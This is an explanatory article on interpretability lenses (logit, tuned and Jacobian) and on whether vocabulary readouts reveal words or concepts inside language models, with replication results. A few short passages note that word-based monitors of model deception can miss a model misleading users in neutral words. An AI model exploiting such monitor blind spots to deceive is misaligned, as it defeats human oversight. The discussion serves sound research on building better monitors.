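# Words and concepts inside language models: when a vocabulary readout shows the idea and when it shows only the word

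## What is the difference between reading a word and reading a concept?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output, often turn a language model's internal numbers back into words. They take a list of numbers from the middle of the computation, rank the model's whole vocabulary by how well each item matches it, and look at the top of the ranking. If "Paris" comes first, the model may be working with the idea of Paris, but the word can also rank first because it has just appeared in the text or because the model is about to output it. Researchers who train a detector for a label such as "true" or "honest" are similarly unsure what it responds to.

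### Tokens, layers and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens are words or pieces of words, and "True" and "true" are usually different tokens because they are spelled differently. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model) for each input token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to.

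A layer makes two additions. Its attention module brings in information from earlier positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks the information at a single position. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as a plain sum:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

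It follows that the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream vector at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the final layer, the model can compute its next token from the vector. The residual stream therefore contains information about both the word the model has just read and the word it is about to write, along with whatever else it holds.

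The model computes the next token using the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The score, or logit, is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

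Suppose the final vector has three numbers instead of thousands, (2, 1, −1), and the rows for "True", "False" and "banana" are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The scores are then 3, −3 and 1. To turn these into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "True" about 88 per cent, "banana" 12 per cent and "False" 0.2 per cent. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this rule in its definition of a language model.

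A researcher can do the same calculation on a vector from a middle layer. The resulting ranking of tokens is called a vocabulary readout, and a method that produces one is called a lens. Lenses differ in how they convert a middle-layer vector into a form that the unembedding matrix can use, but they all assign each token its own direction in the space of activations (the model's internal vectors) and score the activation against it. The direction that a lens assigns to "True" is called the token direction for "True".

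### Concepts as directions

Directions can also represent things that are not tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which an activation can lie far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak at once, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, if *d* is the direction for a concept and *h* is the activation, the dot product *d · h* roughly measures the strength of the concept in *h*. The hypothesis also predicts that adding some of *d* to *h*, or subtracting some, will shift the model's behaviour toward or away from the concept.

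The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak version applies only to some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They also point out that finding a direction that works doesn't mean it is the only one. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stops it refusing, may be one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

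Even where the hypothesis holds, the dot product with a concept's direction can also pick up other concepts. Models appear to represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions (this is the superposition hypothesis, still unproven for large models), so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Take two directions of length 1, for "true" and for "proven", and let their dot product be 0.3. An activation that contains ten units of "proven" and none of "true" then scores 3 on "true". Token directions and concept directions can overlap in the same way. Researchers usually find a concept direction by contrasting examples that have the concept with examples that lack it. The token direction for "True" may overlap with the model's concept direction for truth, if it has one, but the overlap can be small, and other directions overlap with the token direction too.

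### Five ways to get "True"

Suppose, then, that a readout at some position ranks "True" first. At least five different facts could lie behind it.

1. The word occurs in the text. The model is processing a review of the film *True Grit*, and the activation still carries the token it started from, or attention has copied it from a few words back.
2. The model is about to output the word. The prompt is a quiz question, and the activation already leans towards the answer.
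3. The text is about truth. A witness takes an oath, or a suspect sits a polygraph test. The word itself need not appear anywhere.
4. The model treats some statement as true. A story has established that the door is locked, and the rest of the computation runs accordingly: in the continuation, somebody looks for a key.
5. "True" merely accompanied the label in somebody's data. A researcher wanted a direction for true statements and took it from a collection in which the true ones also had the word "True" printed after them. The direction matches the token because of the printing.

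In the last case, unlike the others, the problem is in the data rather than in the passage under study. The printed word is a confound, a property that varies with the intended label, so a detector may track the word instead of the label. Confounds are usually less obvious than this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points to work on very accurate detectors that rely only on the format of the task.

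Ordinary test questions do little to separate the five. Take the prompt "True or False: the Earth orbits the Sun". The word "True" is in the text, the model is about to write it, the topic is the truth of a statement, and a competent model treats the statement as true. Any of these would lead us to expect a readout of "True". Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to answer "False" whenever the statement is correct. The model should then write "False", though it may well still treat the statement as true. Researchers could then use a readout at the point where the model is about to answer to help determine whether it follows the word or the model's judgment of the statement.

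A model can also treat a false statement as true, and a readout of what the model treats as true should reproduce that mistake.

### Words, concepts and propositions

A word is an item of language with a spelling. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Their example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A different word, such as "lender", can also evoke the same financial concept. Some concepts that a model relies on may have no word in any human language, in which case a list of tokens can at best describe them indirectly.

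A proposition is something that can be true or false. "Locked" expresses a concept, and "the door is locked" expresses a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out one standard view, on which propositions are structures built from concepts, and knowing which concepts are active is not enough to determine which proposition the model represents. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Whether a ranked list of words can ever convey that difference is a separate problem. Chalmers adds that one also has to know the model's attitude to the proposition. The model may represent the door's being locked as true, as a goal, or as a supposition within a story.

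Philosophers also distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about the name itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives both examples and adds that every attempt to make the distinction more precise is controversial. A writer can also use and mention a word at once, as when a reporter writes that the minister found the delay "regrettable". Without quotation marks, a sentence can be ambiguous. "Steve has five letters", an example from Chedid's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017), could mean that the name is spelled with five letters or that Steve has five pieces of mail.

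For anyone who builds detectors, the important cases are those in which a writer repeats a claim to reject it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) count these as mention in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Someone who posts that the story about vaccines altering DNA is wrong has to repeat the story's words, and a filter that follows words will treat the correction like the misinformation. Strictly speaking, a plain denial such as "Maria was never honest" still uses the word "honest". But it is convenient to group denial with mention, because both pose the same problem for a readout, in that the word appears without the claim.

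The word "honest" shows how far these things can come apart.

| Sentence | Contains the word "honest" | Involves the concept of honesty | States or implies that Maria was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria was honest with her clients. | yes | yes | yes |
| Maria was never honest with her clients. | yes | yes | no |
| Maria noticed that she had billed a client twice, and wrote to say so before anyone else found out. | no | yes | yes |
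| "Honest" has six letters. | yes | no | no |

A detector for the word would fire on three of these sentences and miss the one that describes an honest act. A detector for the concept should also fire on the denial, because denying that Maria was honest still involves the concept of honesty. Only a detector for the proposition would distinguish Maria being honest from Maria being dishonest. None of the columns covers the model's own honesty, which is usually what people who check models have in mind. A model could write the top sentence while representing Maria as a fraud.

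### Decodable, used, correctly labelled

When a paper reports that a model "encodes" or "represents" truth, it may be making any of three claims. The modest one is that the information is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from the activations. A stronger one is that the model uses the information to produce its output. The third is that the recovered information is truth itself, rather than something correlated with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, observe that researchers often write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from", and they set out what evidence each claim needs.

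Researchers test decodability with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. If a probe predicts well, some direction in the activations correlates with the label. But many different directions may predict it equally well, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which of them, if any, the later layers use. A probe can even score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes, though researchers have devised controls for that. Vocabulary readouts need no training labels, but they don't show whether the model uses the information either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class them as correlational evidence in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

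To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the part of the activation that lies along the candidate direction and see whether the output changes. This intervention gives much stronger evidence, but it has limits. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If altering an activation makes a model refuse, that shows the alteration produces refusal under the test conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

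A direction's label can be wrong even when the direction affects the model's output. Suppose a researcher looks for an honesty direction by contrasting honest replies with dishonest ones, and the honest replies also happen to be more formal. The direction that separates the two groups then fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Adding the direction may change what the model writes, perhaps by making it more formal. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a direction together with the examples used to find it, and that the remedy is to test the direction on other sets of examples, in which honesty and formality don't occur together.

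Some philosophers set stricter conditions for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system must use the information for its task and must also be able to get it wrong. An activation that represents truth, for example, could in principle mark a false statement as true. The paper drops the second condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing about why a system fails. Either way, the possibility of error helps in testing a supposed truth direction. If the direction agrees with the facts even where the model's own answers and actions show that the model is mistaken, the direction probably tracks something other than what the model treats as true.

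Confusing these claims when checking a model for dishonesty leads to both false alarms and missed deception. A monitor that tracks the word "deception" may raise an alarm when the model summarises a novel about a swindler, and miss cases where the model misleads a user in neutral words. Barez and colleagues hold that even when a probe for deceptive reasoning raises an alarm, it takes a targeted intervention to find out whether the alarm is false.

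## What do the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens measure?

The three best-known lenses all finish by applying the unembedding matrix, but they first treat the middle-layer vector differently. The logit lens leaves it unchanged, the tuned lens puts it through a map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens multiplies it by an average derivative. This step strongly affects whether the top-ranked word is the model's next output or something the model is computing along the way.

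### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist decoded the vectors at every layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as though each were the last. The resulting predictions moved more or less steadily towards the model's final answer, according to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The formula is short:

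logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here *h* is the residual stream vector after some layer, *W* is the unembedding matrix, *norm* is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and *softmax* turns scores into probabilities.

The logit lens in effect computes what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to *h*.

The logit lens is informative if a concept in the middle of the model already lies along the direction it will have at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) identifies this as the assumption behind the method, but training doesn't guarantee it. The later layers may add a constant vector to almost every activation, and the lens leaves that vector out. Belrose and colleagues found that the geometry of the activations gradually changes with depth, so layers that are further apart resemble each other less. In Pythia 12B, an open model,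 two dimensions with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers unless researchers remove them.

How much this matters depends on the model. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, so a "True" at the top of such a readout might only be a repeat of the word in the prompt.

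### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair these faults. It has a separate correction for each layer, consisting of a square matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

The matrix corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer, and the vector supplies the constant that the logit lens leaves out. Both start at values that make the tuned lens identical to the logit lens. Training then adjusts them, with the model frozen, to minimize the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the model's final probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Training needs no labeled data because the model's output is the target. It took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

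On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most layers, its average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's. By the same measure, the smallest Pythia model compared, with 160 million parameters, was only 0.0068 bits away from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The tuned lens had far less of this bias and predicted the next token better at every depth.

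But a lens that predicts the output better doesn't always show the intermediate steps better. Suppose a model has to work out "Mars" on the way to answering "red". Training rewards the tuned lens for using any sign that "red" is coming, and the presence of Mars is a strong one, but it doesn't reward the lens for displaying "Mars".

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on how a small change to the vector at one layer and position changes the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*-th number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in the *j*-th number of the earlier-layer vector.

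Because the model is nonlinear, the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. In a single prompt it mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use the model is making of the concept there. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(middle vector at position t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

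Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Each layer has its own matrix *J*, computed from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens of text like the model's pretraining data, though ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two lenses in the paper's tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the derivatives go only as far as the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

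The row of *W·J* for "True" is the token direction for "True" at that layer. An activation that scores highly against it contains something that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to write "True" now or later, though it may not have that effect in the present text. In this sense, the lens measures what a model is disposed to say.

The term "J-space" has more than one meaning in the literature. Gurnee and colleagues use it for the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Barez and colleagues use it for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

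*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can predict anything about legs. At the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24.

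### A toy example

The lenses can give different readouts for the same activation. In a two-dimensional example without normalisation, the activation is h = (1, 3), and the unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "True" and (0, 1) for "the".

The logit lens takes the dot products directly. "True" scores 2×1 + 0×3 = 2 and "the" scores 0×1 + 1×3 = 3, so "the" ranks first.

Now suppose that, on average, increasing the first number of *h* by 1 increases the first number of the final vector by 2, increasing the second number of *h* by 1 increases the second number of the final vector by 0.5, and there are no other effects. Then J has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J·h = (2, 1.5). "True" scores 4 and "the" scores 1.5, so "True" ranks first. The later layers tend to amplify the first number and shrink the second, and the logit lens doesn't account for that.

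A tuned lens for the same layer might learn only the offset b = (0, 4), perhaps because "the" is such a common word. The scores become 2 for "True" and 7 for "the". The offset adds four points to "the" for every activation. For h = (3, 1), the logit lens would score "True" at 6 and "the" at 1, while the tuned lens would score "True" at 6 and "the" at 5.

All three rankings are computed correctly. The model could well be about to write "the" while storing "True" for a later word.

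### The same prompts through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in its ranking at some layers, but below the predicted output. Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead.

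For a larger comparison, they put together six sets of prompts, covering word association, multi-step facts, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Every prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared neither in the text nor as the predicted output. They counted the concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top *k* tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of *k* into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and association and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for association and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token displayed little else. Changing an activation along the Jacobian lens's directions also altered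 the model's answers more than changing it along the other lenses' directions.

The order was reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength of the Jacobian lens. It at least means that the same lenses can rank in opposite orders on tests of next-token prediction and tests of unspoken concepts, which matters for the replications below.

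However, the concept test used only intermediates that were single tokens and known in advance. It doesn't measure how often a lens ranks an irrelevant word first when there is no known intermediate.

### Why a derivative differs from a trained predictor

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the rest of the model with a simple linear step, but they behave very differently. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, suggests that this is because the tuned lens is a trained predictor and the Jacobian lens is a derivative. In training, the tuned lens learns what usually follows when an activation represents basketball, including associations that only later layers will compute. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of very slightly strengthening the basketball representation, a change too small to set off that later computation.

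This is a good intuition, but it can't be the whole story. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average Jacobian with ordinary linear regression. Let *y* be the average of the present and later final-layer vectors. The best linear prediction of *y* from *h*, in the sense of least squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian *equals* W*. A derivative would then pick up exactly the same associations as a regression.

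A regression and an average derivative can give different results, as a small example shows. Suppose the strength of "Mars" in an activation is always either 0 or 10, and the later layers add ten units of "red" if it is above 5 and none if it is below. In a regression, each unit of "Mars" goes with one unit of "red". The derivative is zero, because a tiny change at 0 or at 10 never crosses the threshold. If the strengths were instead spread in a bell curve around 5, a tiny change would push some activations across the threshold, and the average derivative would match the regression slope, provided the threshold is a steep slope rather than a jump. So the reviewer's explanation depends on activations being far from Gaussian, which is plausible because most concepts are absent from most texts.

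The tuned lens predicts only the output at the present position, while the Jacobian lens also covers the output at all later positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position, and the reviewer notes that these did only slightly better than the logit lens on the concept tests, which suggests that most of the measured gain comes from including later positions. In the spider example, "spider" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear within a sentence or two. Gurnee and colleagues informally judged that the restricted version was still better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

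Yan and colleagues split the error of the Jacobian lens into two parts. One arises because no linear map can reproduce a nonlinear model, and the other because activations aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both parts were smaller in layers closer to the output. This is one reason to distrust readouts from early layers, where a single matrix approximates most of the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant meant to reduce the problem. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

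### Near-term tokens and concepts in one matrix

The average behind *J* runs over every pair of an earlier and a later position, but the pairs don't contribute equally. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair, which they call its energy, and found that a small share of pairs held most of the total. The strong pairs formed two patterns. In one, the later position was the same as the earlier one or close to it, so the effect was on the token about to come. In the other, a few positions affected many later ones, or took in effects from many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate this second pattern with concepts that the model makes available across the text. Their account of the readout is then

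J ≈ (effects on the present and nearby positions) + (effects through a few influential positions)

with the first part producing near-term token predictions, or "short horizons", and the second producing "sparse concepts".

If the division were clean, deleting the first part would produce a lens for concepts. They tried this on Qwen3-8B, using the same six kinds of task as Gurnee and colleagues. The table's next-token column gives the average number of final layers, counting back from the end, at which the top token matched the actual next token. The concept column gives the average number of layer-and-position combinations at which a known intermediate was in the top ten.

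| Pairs of positions used to build J | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20 per cent | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1 per cent | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same-position pairs only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same-position pairs | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping weak pairs helped, which suggests that many of them add noise. The attempt to separate the two abilities failed. A lens built only from same-position pairs kept about nine tenths of the concept score, and removing those pairs made concept recovery worse. Yan and colleagues concede that the abilities are more tightly linked than their account suggested, and they describe the work as unfinished.

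The Jacobian lens therefore has no setting that shows concepts and leaves out upcoming words. The mathematical account explains why both appear, but it doesn't help us tell whether a given "True" is a concept or an upcoming word. The second pattern also calls for caution because a position with strong effects need not represent a concept. The reviewer's team left out the first four tokens of every text because their vectors were unusually large, and such positions can dominate an average without having much to do with meaning.

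### Early layers, late layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Jacobian lens readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they tend to show the same words at neighbouring positions, as would be expected if they followed the topic of a passage. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. All three lenses agree in the final layers, and a "True" that appears only in those layers is most likely just the model's output.

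Noise in the early layers is harder to interpret, because the model may have nothing there that it could put into words, or it may have something the lens can't display. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they ran one relevant test that doesn't use a lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model seems to change at the depth where readouts become legible, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

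### Common words and split words

Frequent tokens can rank at the top even when nothing in the text favours them. One cause is the final normalisation in models such as GPT-2, which ends by adding a fixed vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that each token's score is therefore the sum of a part that depends on the activation and a constant that doesn't. In GPT-2, this constant has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens tend to start with higher scores in any lens that uses this normalisation.

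The tuned lens can also favor common tokens through its vector *b*. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens dominate its early-layer readouts and tested whether training had caused this. The most frequent token still dominated when training updated the lens for it a thousand times less often. The paper concludes that the readouts reflect what the early activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of *b*, which is the same for every input. These findings are compatible because when an activation contains little that helps predict the output, the best guess is a common word. In that case, "the" at the top of an early readout reflects how common the word is overall and shouldn't be described as the model's first idea.

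Spelling causes a different kind of trouble. One idea may be divided among "True", "true" and equivalents in other languages. These near-duplicates can fill the top of the list and make one concept look like several, or each can rank too low to notice. Longer words break into pieces. In a transcript involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens displayed "black" and "ext", and a reader who didn't know the plot might have thought of a colour. For "photosynthesis" the best it managed was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" that has directions for whole words, which it derives from passages where the word would come next. It recovered both words, but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does. (Other methods produce phrases or whole sentences instead of single tokens.)

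The choice of summary statistic can change a result. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tracked how highly the Jacobian lens ranked a known concept, using the concept's percentile in the vocabulary. First and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001 in percentile, so this measure barely separates a concept at the top of the list from one too far down for a reader to notice. Switching between two ways of scoring the readouts moved the depth at which the concept was most visible by about fifteen layers.

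### Replications on open models

The first results from an attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 seemed to refute it. The test used 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's most probable next token. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium (355 million), the Jacobian lens did better at one layer of 23, by a single place in the ranking. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

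The replication also showed how much of a lens's apparent accuracy can come from word frequency. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, the correct token's median rank under the logit lens was 43. Removing the constant that favours common tokens worsened it to 910. The same change worsened the median rank under the Jacobian lens from 2,759 to 40,992 in a vocabulary of about 50,000, which is worse than random order would give. In another trial, keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in *J* made the Jacobian lens come out ahead at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces.

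The replication, however, scored how well each lens recovered output tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that the Jacobian lens does this poorly in a far larger model as well, so the main result agrees with theirs. The result of a second test is harder to dismiss. It scored the tokens that came one to five positions later, which the Jacobian lens ought to handle better, but the logit lens scored higher again. On GPT-2 medium its lead was larger at five positions than at one. Both tests looked only for words that appeared in the text, not for unspoken concepts. The results are good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to predict the output of small models. They provide little evidence about whether the lens recovers "Mars" or "spider", and models of this size may not do much multi-step reasoning for it to recover.

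*JLence*, a hobbyist's replication on four somewhat larger models, supports the idea that model size matters. It recorded how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens led in the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter version, with 10.7 per cent against 2.7 per cent at layer 19. It also led in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B. These results don't fit neatly with the finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's output. The trend may not continue as models grow, or the choice of measure may matter.

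*JLence* also includes a more relevant test, a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. On Gemma 2 9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. Since "Paris" is the answer, this alone shows only an earlier prediction. But "France", which the model had to work out and didn't need to write, ranked just below "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40. This is only one prompt, though, and "France" might rank highly simply because it is related to "Paris".

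Lenses for larger open models are now easy to obtain. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers readouts for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies fitted matrices for models of up to 122 billion parameters. However, few people have published systematic tests using these tools.

The most careful independent test is by the reviewer and two collaborators, who fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 sequences and wrote new prompts to suit the model. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The team also counts word association as a success despite low scores, because relevant words ranked well above others when they read the examples. On multi-step facts, intervening on the final answer worked better than intervening on the intermediate concept, possibly because pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related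 to tell apart. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, and the reviewer can't say whether the cause was a mistake in the experiment or a weaker model.

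## When does a vocabulary readout follow a concept the model is using?

A readout alone doesn't show whether the model uses the top word. To test this, researchers change the activation along that word's token direction and check whether the output changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, using the Jacobian lens's token directions. In these experiments, changing the activation along the direction of a word in the readout can change the model's answer to one question about a passage without affecting its answer to another.

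### Swapping one word for another

The main intervention is a swap. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the direction for "France" and 1 unit of the direction for "China". After the swap it contains 1 unit of "France" and 5 of "China", and everything at right angles to these two directions stays as it was. In symbols:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Here the columns of *V* are the two token directions, *V⁺* is its pseudoinverse (which recovers the two amounts even when the directions overlap), and *swap* exchanges the two entries of *c*. A double-strength swap subtracts and adds twice as much. In this example, it leaves −3 units of "France" and 9 of "China".

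In the simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the answer, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most probable outputs in 88 per cent of trials. This alone is weak evidence about concepts, because the "Rugby" direction was chosen for its tendency to make the model write that word.

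The evidence is better when the swapped word isn't the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, but replacing "spider" with "ant" internally changes its answer to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts that each had one unspoken intermediate step, which they replaced with a random concept from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

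Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the first swap doesn't just alter the answer directly, as it might if the direction for "spider" overlapped with the direction for "8". In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

An arithmetic prompt gives a more direct check. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 goes through 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, and when they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70. Both answers are correct for the steps that remained after the swap. If the direction for "63" only pushed the model towards an associated answer, both swaps should have produced the same answer. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without relying on the token directions for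 those numbers.

### One swap, many questions

Another test is whether different computations use the same direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four prompts about France. When the same swap replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. The four computations therefore at least respond to the same direction. Anthropic goes further and concludes that they all read one shared representation, because if each question had its own copy, the swap should have changed no more than one answer. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the swap covers every text position and a whole band of layers, and it would change several copies at once if they lay along the same direction.

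The full experiment had sixteen kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, which gave twelve possible swaps per question and 192 trials in total. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new item in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

Success varied widely by category. At single strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. The other 34 successes were month and animal swaps, mostly months. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer, often with the new answer ranked somewhere below it. Doubling the strength helped, so some swaps probably failed because they were too weak.

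Failures were also more common when the original word had been only weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues measured the word's presence by the cosine similarity between the activation and the word's token direction, and this similarity predicted success well. A strong readout is therefore some evidence that the model is using the concept, at least for questions of this kind.

The paper offers two explanations for the problem with number words. The model may handle small numbers in a part of the activation that the lens doesn't cover, or its working representation of four may not match the token "four". The problem doesn't seem to affect all numbers, since swaps of 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic example.

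### A readable word that has no effect

In the passage experiment, the same fact, the language of a text, is needed for several tasks. Gurnee and colleagues used eight short texts whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the text, or say whether the text switches language partway through. For each task, they replaced the language's token direction with another language's at the positions of the question.

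| Task, for a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch language? (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

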